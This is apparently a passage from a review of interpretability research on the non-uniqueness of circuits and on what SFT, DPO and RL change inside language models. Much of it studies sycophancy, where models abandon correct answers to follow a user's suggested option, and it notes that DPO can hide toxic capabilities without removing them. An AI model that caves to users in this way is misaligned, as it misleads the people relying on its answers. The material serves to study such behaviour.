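With $|E|$ as the total number of connections, the fourth penalty is

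$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The search produced two circuits, A with 1,158 connections (3.56% of the total) and B with 1,289 (3.97%). Each chose the right name on every test prompt with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. That overlap is very small, though about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. On a set of grammar tests and a task about completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

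The penalty explains part of this. Two searches that differed only in their random seed found name-task circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

### Backup heads and the effect of zeros

Wang and colleagues had already found that when they disabled the heads GPT-2 small normally uses to copy the name in this task, backup heads took over. Chen and colleagues argue that their result is different because backup heads stay largely inactive until something else fails, whereas circuits like A and B are both active in normal operation.

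Their test does not fully establish this. To test A, they set every connection outside it to zero, including nearly all of B, so the test only requires each circuit to work when most of the other is missing. They also did the opposite, removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. If A and B could each produce the answer independently, B should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or some of the other remaining connections interfere with B.

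There is some evidence for a shared core. Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the overlap penalty, and 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. They emphasise how few that is compared with the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, but 20 random sets of this size would almost never share even one connection. A circuit made up of only those 11 connections also got over 90% of the answers right.

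An exhaustive search within those 11 found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), then to the output. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single connection is indispensable, but the three matter as a group.

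They could also find small circuits that avoided all three connections, as long as they searched separately on sentences where the correct name comes first and sentences where it comes second. But splitting the task makes it easier, because if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by repeating the first name without detecting which name occurs twice.

The three-connection circuit shows how zeros can change what a component does. Wang and colleagues had found that head 7 in layer 10 lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the tiny circuit, the head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would probably lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. That gives the right answer, although the same head works against it in the intact model.

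Setting deleted connections to zero also makes circuits less alike. Chen and colleagues checked this with ACDC, an older method that works backwards through the model and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the output. They varied only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. When deleted connections carried activations from another prompt, 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them (29%). With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did (4%). When the connections outside a circuit carry zeros, the circuit has to supply everything that later components need, including information unrelated to the names.

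How much the circuits overlap also depends on the standard for success. With a third method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Much of the variety therefore comes from tests that are easy to pass, but even under the stricter conditions, the searches did not all find the same circuit.

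### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for the right name, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. There are far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, so many circuits must have nearly the same effect.

There are 184,756 possible circuits made of 10 connections chosen from 20. If a circuit's total effect on a prompt is always a whole number from −100 to 100, there are only 201 possible effects, so at least 920 circuits must have the same one. With two prompts, there are 201² = 40,401 possible pairs of effects, so at least five circuits must agree on both. With three prompts, there are over 8 million combinations, so no two circuits have to agree on all three.

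A real model has far more possible circuits, but a demanding test also has many prompts and possible outputs. The proof is also weakened because it treats the network as approximately linear and because its counting step shows only that two circuits match each other. Their match with the full model is a separate assumption. The argument makes it plausible that a given model has multiple circuits, but doesn't show how many.

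### Different wiring, same computation

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu (also an author of *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read five random words, a sixth word, ten more, and then the first five again, and had to predict the sixth. Versions of the task differed only in how common the words were in the pretraining text. They ran ACDC three times on each model for each of four frequency bands and for a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits.

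The models at first seemed to have different circuits for common and rare words. In every model, circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the rarest of the four bands used 3.2% of the connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common.

Tests of what the circuits do suggested otherwise. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this shared set did almost as well as the full circuits. They also replaced the internal state at the final token with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. In the same four models, this changed the output to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

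The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

Another of their main results is harder to interpret because it is unclear which connections the test added. They added each band's "specific" connections, defined as those found in only one condition, to the connections found in all five. Accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on the band's own. This increase equals the whole gap between the shared connections and the full circuit, yet they report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing.

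Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their method could have found a difference by training small transformers to copy a word under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The method detected that these two computations were different. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result to the copying task. They did not test whether rare and common words involve different features within a component, so a difference at that level remains possible.

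How many mechanisms a model has for a task thus depends on the level of description. For copying in the 1.4B model, the connections varied greatly across conditions, but every condition included all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word to be copied. At the level of the algorithm, there may be only one mechanism. Chen and colleagues' two circuits also look more similar at the level of components, sharing 64% of the heads and blocks that appear in either. This overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because each circuit includes about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

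The level also affects how well a circuit scores. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, not just the connections that the search selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all five conditions this way, accuracy in the 1.4B model rose by 85 percentage points. A high score for a set of heads is therefore poor evidence for a particular account of how they are connected.

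### When the prompts change the mechanism

Making the words rarer did not detectably change how the Pythia models copied them, but other changes to a task do seem to matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports experiments on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks are indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence and *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in a particular box. The experiments used 32 variants of these tasks that differ in complexity, wording or subject matter. Attribution patching found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, and 200 other prompts tested whether that circuit also worked for related variants.

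| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5, for example, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Failures like this are better evidence of different mechanisms than low overlap, because they concern what the circuits can do. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the clearest cases. Where only one transferred, one mechanism might include the other, or the two might partly overlap. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs.

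A circuit found on a mixed set of prompts can hide such differences. In Llama-3.1, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the separate addition circuit, 55% only in the separate entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both. A researcher could not tell from the high faithfulness alone that the circuit combined two mechanisms. The same could happen with caving if some prompts give the user's opinion and others claim, say, that a professor chose B.

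One remedy is to group prompts by which connections seem important for each one, then find a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest pairs. However, only four of the seven showed a clear corresponding difference in what the groups' circuits could do, and random grouping produced a difference in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

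Grouping prompts assumes that similar prompts use similar parts of the model, and whether they do depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, and their circuits of neurons were the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models they tested, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

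The choice of method also affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. Circuits of heads and blocks that the same method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, compared with 23% for circuits that two methods found for the same task. A researcher who found one circuit with each method could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

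### Finding the same algorithm in many places

Even a perfect circuit may have more than one interpretation. Statisticians call a parameter *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations of neural networks, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

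There is more than one way to compute XOR. An algorithm could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. The experiments found several kinds of ambiguity in such networks:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without any errors.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
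- Different algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly.
- A single algorithm matched the network in several places.

The last two results concern *causal abstraction*, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers choose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then run the algorithm on one input with a variable set to the value it takes on another input, and make the matching replacement in the network. If the network and the algorithm always give the same output after such changes, the match is perfect. This test is much stricter than comparing ordinary outputs, but incompatible explanations of these small networks still passed it.

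Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that causal abstraction is too permissive if researchers can use any mapping between a network and an algorithm. Suppose a network's middle layer just stores both inputs. A powerful mapping could calculate "at least one input is 1" from that layer, even if the network never does. The algorithm would then seem to be present in the network, although only the mapping calculated the result. Probes have the same problem because they can extract information that a model does not use.

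Restricting the mapping, for example to single heads or to directions in activation space, makes a match more informative. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables in that form.

An explanation may not always need to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or help people control it. Two incompatible explanations could both pass that test, and either might satisfy a developer but would not satisfy someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

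### How to state a claim about a circuit

Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit as causally relevant, but as one of many that can support the task. Claims about a circuit should therefore name the intervention and the prompts. For caving, such a claim might be, "On these 500 questions, replacing the outputs of these ten heads with their outputs on prompts without the hint reduces caving from 70% to 20%." That would be evidence that the heads are necessary for caving under those conditions, and the reverse patch would test whether they are sufficient.

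Neither result would justify calling the ten heads "the caving circuit", because other heads might have the same effect and a differently worded hint might work through other parts of the model. This may not matter to a developer who wants to reduce caving, as long as changing the ten heads works on realistic prompts and does little other damage.

Whether a circuit is the only one matters more when researchers compare checkpoints to find out what training changed. In the 1.4B Pythia model, three ACDC searches on the same frequency band, each with newly generated prompts, found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections. Two checkpoints could therefore appear to have very different circuits even if training had changed nothing relevant. To attribute a difference to training, researchers need to repeat the search at each checkpoint and show that circuits differ more between checkpoints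 than within one. They also need to test whether each checkpoint's circuit works in the other.

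## What post-training changes inside the model

Suppose a researcher has repeated the circuit search at two checkpoints and confirmed that they differ inside. The training stage between them may have done any of four things to a mechanism:

- *built* it, where the earlier checkpoint had nothing that could do the job
- *strengthened* it, so that the same components have a larger effect on the same prompts
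- *changed when the model uses it*, so that it now responds to prompts that used to leave it inactive
- *routed around* it, so that it still works but no longer determines the output

Several of these changes can produce the same output. If a model stops producing toxic language, for example, training may have erased its ability to do so or only bypassed it. The table gives an intervention that would help identify each kind of change.

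| Change | The earlier checkpoint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| built | no component does the job, in any prompt format | give the later model the earlier weights for the new components: the behaviour should disappear |
| strengthened | the same components do the job more weakly | insert their later activations into the earlier model: the behaviour should rise to the later level |
| used at different times | the same components do the job, but on other prompts | supply the signal that triggers them: the earlier model should now show the behaviour |
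| routed around | the components produce a behaviour that later vanishes | block the new route in the later model: the old behaviour should return |

No single test is decisive. For instance, copied weights have to work with inputs from the rest of the receiving model, so a copy can fail for reasons unrelated to the question. A stage can also do several of these things at once.

### Strengthening, wrapping and bypassing

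Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a clear case of strengthening. Their prompts listed the object in each of seven boxes, and the model had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% right. Two versions with extra training on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to this task, got 82%.

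In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads pass along the position of the right object in the list, and others use that position to fetch the object's name. The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in the arithmetic models, with the output of every other head fixed at its average. The circuit scored 72% and 73%, which is 88% and 89% of the full models' accuracy and higher than the full Llama-7B's score.

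To find out which step had improved, they gave both models the same prompt and inserted head outputs from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B, a method they call *cross-model activation patching*. Replacing only the outputs of the name-fetching heads raised Llama-7B to the level of the arithmetic models.

Training had also added heads to the circuits. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones. The added heads had the same roles as the original ones, so the algorithm had not changed, but more heads now carried it out.

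Two other studies from 2024 are the usual references for wrapping and bypassing. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can act as a thin wrapper that changes how an existing ability shows up in the output but not the ability itself. Prakash and colleagues point out that this work used transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into network weights, so it was less certain that the result would hold for ordinary language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues, studied models that DPO had made less toxic. It found that DPO bypassed the capabilities behind toxic output without removing them, so a developer who looked only at the model's outputs would wrongly think they were gone.

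### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues followed one mechanism through the stages of two post-training pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They used four kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong option: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and an example in which the same question appears with the wrong label. Besides caving, they measured *susceptibility*, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the option $X$ that it points to:

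$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue})$$

Susceptibility registers shifts that are too small to change the answer.

They sorted the important attention heads by where each one attends from the last token of the prompt. A *reader* is a head whose strongest attention is most often on the letter of the cued option. A *writer* attends mostly to other tokens, but replacing its output with its output from the uncued prompt changes many answers back to the correct option. In three of five models, replacing the outputs of eight heads together in this way reversed most of the caving across all four kinds of cue.

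There is only thin evidence, all from Gemma-2 2B, that the heads work as their names suggest, with readers picking up the letter and writers passing it to the output. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switched answers. When the writers' outputs were held at their values from the cued prompt, the same patch reversed only one, so the readers' effect passes through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten answers, and only three with the writers held fixed, so the writers also pass on the effects of other heads.

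Attention to the letter in the cue is also an unreliable sign that a head is reading the cue, because the same letter appears in the list of options. On prompts with no cue, the reader heads' strongest attention fell on a given wrong letter in 4% of cases where the model answered correctly, and in 22% to 47% of cases where it chose that letter. Some apparent reading may be attention to the answer the model is about to give. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the labels only descriptively and base their causal claims on interventions.

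### Chat format and plain text

If post-training created these heads, base models should not cave, and most of them rarely do in chat format. The table gives the caving rate (%) for base models and the assistants made from them, on questions that both answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Base, chat | Assistant, chat | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
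| Gemma-2 9B | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |

The first four base models answered only 11% to 16% of the uncued questions correctly in chat format. Because a model can only give up a correct answer if it first gets the question right, the comparison uses just 31 to 51 questions for each of these models. In plain text, a format that base models process normally, they often give up correct answers. The apparent increase from training disappears in Gemma-2 2B, reverses in Gemma-2 9B and Llama, and remains only in OLMo-2. Even there, it is significant when Gupta and colleagues score the probabilities of the letters (p = 0.04) but not when they score the generated text (p = 0.21).

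The plain-text results show that cue-following was present before post-training. They are behavioural, so a base model might still use different components from the post-trained model when it caves. They also do not mean that post-training protects users from a model that caves, since users meet the assistant in chat format.

One test of whether base models and assistants use the same attention heads when they cave to a cue resets a whole attention layer at the last token to its output on the prompt without the cue. Resetting the most effective layer removed an average of 51% of caving in the base models and 54% in the assistants. In three of the five models, the most effective layer was the same in the base and assistant versions. This is only weak evidence that they use the same heads, because the test covered few models and reset whole layers rather than individual heads.

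### Copying the base model's weights

Swapping weights tests more directly whether training changed the heads. In Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, Gupta and colleagues replaced the query and output weights of three readers and three writers with those from the base model. The query weights determine what a head looks for, and the output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If SFT had produced caving by changing these weights, restoring the base versions should have reduced it.

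Caving barely changed, going from 80% to between 81% and 82%. In Gemma-2 2B's assistant, it fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. For Tülu, copying the key and value weights also made no difference.

To check whether this null result arose because copying weights never does much, Gupta and colleagues copied them in the other direction, from the SFT checkpoint into the base model, starting from the bottom of the network. Copying only the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers raised caving in chat format from 21% to 57%. Copying the first 12 layers raised it to 90%, above the SFT checkpoint's rate. The changes in these early layers, well before the readers and writers, are therefore enough to produce caving in chat format.

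The copying experiment shows only that the difference in caving does not depend on the copied weights. A copied head still receives its input from the assistant's other layers, which SFT has also changed. SFT could also have created some other component that contributes to caving.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

If the heads exist in the base model but stay inactive in chat format, a little training should activate them. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 updates on 200 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, none of which contained a cue. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them.

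The test used 400 cued questions on which Meta's own assistant caves, meaning that it answers with the cued option. Caving rates here are shares of all the cued prompts. Three models, each trained on a different sample of 200 examples, caved on 86% to 94% of the prompts. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, trained on 939,000 examples, caved on 80%. Patching eight heads that Gupta and colleagues had found in Meta's assistant undid 54% to 73% of the switched answers in the new models, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Even training on 200 examples of code raised caving to between 81% and 91%, though patching the same eight heads then undid less of it (37% to 58%).

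Some of this increase in cue-following comes from the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format. In that format, the base model gave the correct letter on about 3% of uncued prompts. After training on 200 examples, it did so on 48% to 54%, compared with 73% for the SFT checkpoint.

Even without further training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22% to 69%. Patching three reader heads and three writer heads undid 53% of the answers that the cue had switched, while patching random heads undid at most 7%. Because this experiment used only the base model's weights, it is the best evidence that these heads can produce caving before post-training. Nearly all of the effect came from the writers, which undid 48% when patched alone, compared with 2% for the readers.

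The chat format itself seems to contribute to caving. The same eight texts caused caving on 46% of prompts when written with chat roles, but on none when written as questions and answers without them. The comparison covered 41 prompts that the model could answer correctly with either version. However, those prompts came from only 11 questions, and Gupta and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance.

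Finally, they averaged the difference between the SFT checkpoint's internal state and the base model's at layer 12, using prompts without cues, and added the resulting vector to the base model at one token. Caving rose from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts. A random vector had no effect. This result fits much better with SFT changing when the model uses an existing mechanism than with SFT building a new one, because the added vector is a signal to components the base model already has.

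### What the RL stage adds

Gupta and colleagues next compared each DPO checkpoint with the RL checkpoint that followed it, in Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 at 7B, 13B and 32B. With up to four question sets per model, they ran 13 tests. Susceptibility rose during RL in 12 of them, and 11 of the rises remained significant after Bonferroni correction. The rises were typically a few percentage points of probability, ranging from 0.9 (OLMo 2 13B on the four standard cues) to 11.6 (OLMo 2 7B on arithmetic).

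The exception was Tülu 3 at 70B, where susceptibility changed by −0.001. The released RL update at 70B is 45 times smaller, relative to the size of the weights, than the update at 8B, so it could hardly have changed susceptibility. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models are immune.

Tülu 3's RL reward does not favour agreeing with the user, so the increase looks like a side effect. But the reward may not be the cause, because no comparison run continued training for as long with a different reward. In the OLMo 3 32B chain described earlier, hint-following fell at the RL stage, so RL does not always increase cue-following.

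### Swapping attention between checkpoints

The rise at the RL stage leaves open what changed inside. Gupta and colleagues suspected the attention patterns in the six layers just below the lowest layer with a reader, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tülu 3 8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo 2 7B. They tested this as follows:

1. Run the DPO and RL checkpoints on the same prompt and record how strongly every head in these layers attends to every token.
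2. Run the RL checkpoint again, replacing its attention patterns in the six layers with those from DPO. Everything else uses the RL checkpoint's own weights.
3. Measure how far susceptibility moves towards the DPO level.
4. Do the same in reverse, giving the DPO checkpoint the RL patterns.

With $S$ for susceptibility, the fraction of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{RL with DPO attention}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}$$

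For example, if susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO and 0.46 after RL, and the swap lowers the RL checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.42, then $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the swap left the gap unchanged, and 1 means it closed the gap.

On suggested-answer cues, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tülu and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo. Correct answers to questions without cues stayed correct. The samples are small (57 and 54 questions), and so are the differences being divided up. In a related test on the same kind of cue, the two checkpoints differed by about 0.06 in each pipeline.

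Swapping any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so the choice of controls matters. A rule fixed in advance required the chosen layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as the best control set that contained none of them and no reader layers. This failed in Tülu, where two of the random sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer, and moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference.

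Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets of layers for each pipeline, avoiding the six chosen layers, the reader layers and the writer layer. All 80 results were below 0.3 in size, the threshold they had set for no transfer. This is good evidence that swapping random layers does not produce the effect. But they decided to treat the writer layer separately only after seeing the first results, and tested it on the same questions. Swapping that layer alone moved 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference in Tülu, about as much as swapping the six layers they had predicted. So the evidence for a region that includes the writer layer is stronger than the evidence for those six layers in particular.

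The swap shows that most of the difference in susceptibility passes through attention in the middle of the network, but it doesn't locate the weights that RL changed. RL could have changed only the first few layers and still altered attention in layers 10 to 15, because a head's attention pattern depends on the residual stream it receives from earlier layers.

When Gupta and colleagues transferred parts of the attention computation separately, the queries had the largest effect, moving 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tülu. In another experiment, they scaled the readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint's level. This had a smaller effect, moving about 0.37 of the difference in OLMo and none in Tülu.

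### How far the cue-following results reach

The researchers kept a log of rules for judging their experiments, written before the runs they applied to. They dated the entries themselves and no outside record confirms the dates, so the log is weaker than preregistration. Only four of the 13 stage tests had such rules. Across the whole study, 13 rules were not met, all listed in an appendix. The failures include the first set of swap controls, a requirement that matching attention move at least 0.6 of the difference in all four cases (one reached 0.51), and an early attempt to compare DPO and RL with strong cues, which failed because both checkpoints already caved almost every time.

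The circuit also explains much less outside multiple-choice questions. When a user stated a wrong belief about an open-ended trivia question, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it reversed four of 56, one more than the best random set. This is a serious limit because most sycophancy in ordinary conversation involves no option letters.

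Gupta and colleagues make a good case that post-training did not create these heads, at least in the models where they copied weights or patched the base model. They also have strong evidence that a small amount of assistant training makes the heads active in chat format, because fine-tuning, dialogue in the prompt and an added vector all produce the effect. The behavioural evidence for strengthening by RL covers two pipelines at several sizes, but the internal explanation is based on only one pair of checkpoints in each.

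The study does not rule out that post-training built something else, and it did not isolate the cause of the RL increase. It also does not show that cue-following comes from ordinary text, since a base model's training data can already include assistant-style examples.

### Following the prompt over memory

Deference is more useful when a user supplies a document that contradicts what the model remembers, because the user usually wants the model to follow the document. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), which has the same lead author as the cue-following study, examines this kind of deference in nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each trained in a different way. Since all nine start from the same model, differences between them come from the training recipe.

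The recipes had very different effects. On questions where the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, the starting model followed the prompt 55.8% of the time. Five versions of GRPO, a form of RL that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, raised this to between 56.3% and 59.5%. SFT on examples of such conflicts raised it to 62.0%, and DPO to 64.6%. On a dataset that matched DPO's training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. Most of the GRPO versions used a reward that did not target this behaviour, so their small effect is weak evidence about RL in general.

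Gupta and Gupta then disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most. They repeated this in six of the trained versions, and each list shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's. Two random lists would rarely share even one. Training had improved the behaviour, which still depended on almost the same heads. None of these conflict heads were among those used for recalling facts from memory, and removing them barely affected that task.

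They also computed a direction using only the starting model, before any training. They took its average internal state when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average state when it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction lowered the rate of following the prompt by 27.6 percentage points in the DPO model and 40.5 points in the conflict-trained SFT model, compared with subtracting a random vector of the same size. It also made more answers indecisive (in the DPO model, 41% compared with 27%), so some of the drop probably comes from answers that no longer clearly followed either the prompt or memory.

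Adding the direction to the starting model is the cleaner test, because making a model less decisive is unlikely to raise the rate. Adding a moderate amount raised the rate from 46.7% to 56.9% on 137 questions. DPO raised it to 75.9% on the same questions, so this single direction reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. This is good evidence that DPO strengthened something already present. But most of the gain remains unexplained, and Gupta and Gupta say they cannot rule out new computation elsewhere. Their starting model was also already an assistant, so an earlier post-training stage could have built the mechanism that DPO strengthened.

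### Circuits that move during training

These results might suggest that a developer could find the important components first and then train only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this strategy and found that the map goes out of date. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and searched for the circuit again and again during training. To measure how far it had moved, they added up the changes in each connection's causal effect $I$ between two checkpoints $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

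$$CD = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_\theta(i \to j) - I_{\theta'}(i \to j) \right|$$

The *circuit distance* is rescaled so that tasks can be compared. It grew during training on every task, including one on which the model started with over 85% accuracy. Connections that involve attention changed much more than those that involve feed-forward blocks.

In a second experiment, *Navigating by Old Maps* trained only 800 components, chosen by a circuit search before training, and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but hardly better than training 800 random components. Choosing components by circuit search did help when the search allowed a larger circuit, or when the circuit came from a model that had already undergone ordinary training, which a developer would not have in advance.

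This result and the stable heads in the two Gupta studies could both be true of the same model, because the measures differ. Circuit distance rises whenever a connection's effect changes, even if the same connections remain the most important and only get stronger. A list of the top eight heads would not show such changes.

Some of the movement may also be noise. *Navigating by Old Maps* searched for each circuit on different samples of the same data and found that attention circuits varied more between samples than feed-forward ones, which may explain part of the attention circuits' larger distances. The failure to beat random components doesn't depend on this variation, and it is a reason for caution when editing a model based on an earlier circuit.

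### Does RL preserve more than SFT?

Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, and several studies have found that RL causes less of this forgetting than SFT does. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained the model on science questions using each method and searched for the attention heads involved before and after. The original circuit had 297 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and kept 68%.

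The original circuit contains 51.6% of the model's heads, so much of the overlap would occur by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 about 51%. The SFT model's overlap is only 6 points above chance, while the RL model's is 17 points above it. After this correction, the RL circuit still overlaps more with the original, and the SFT circuit looks almost unrelated to it. SFT may have thoroughly reorganised the circuit, or the low overlap may only reflect variation between searches. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report repeated searches on the unchanged starting model, which would show how much the results vary.

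The design also makes the comparison hard to interpret. According to the method description, RL started from the SFT model, which would mean that RL restored heads that SFT had dropped. But in the plot of retention during training, both methods start from the intact original circuit, and after two passes through the data SFT had kept 59.0% of it and RL 72.5%. SFT also learned the science task faster, so part of its larger change may come from learning more. At the highest scores on the new task, though, RL kept 15.8 points more of the circuit. Because the comparison covers one model and one task, its explanation of why RL forgets less is a reasonable hypothesis.

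### From left to right to filling in blanks

In all the cases so far, the model still predicts the next token. A more drastic kind of post-training turns such a model into a *masked diffusion model*, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the diffusion models made from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively.

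They used attribution patching to pick the 1,000 most important connections in each model for four tasks. Indirect object identification and naming a year later than a given one depend mainly on earlier text. Filling a gap in a passage and *Countdown*, which asks for a calculation that combines given numbers to reach a target, depend on the whole sequence. The table shows how many connections the parent and diffusion models share, as a percentage of the connections picked in either, and the average layer at which the important computation takes place.

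| Task | Models | Shared connections | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen → Dream | 19.3% | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 8.8% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen → Dream | 29.0% | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 5.4% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 0.8% | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 3.2% | 17.1 → 5.3 |
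| Gap filling | Qwen → Dream | 22.5% | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Gap filling | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | 1.8% | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the task requires looking ahead. The shift in depth supports this in both pairs. The overlap figures fit this conclusion less well, since Dream shares more connections with Qwen on gap filling than on indirect objects. The connections that both models use for indirect objects still matter, since removing them reduced accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% after removing the same number of other connections.

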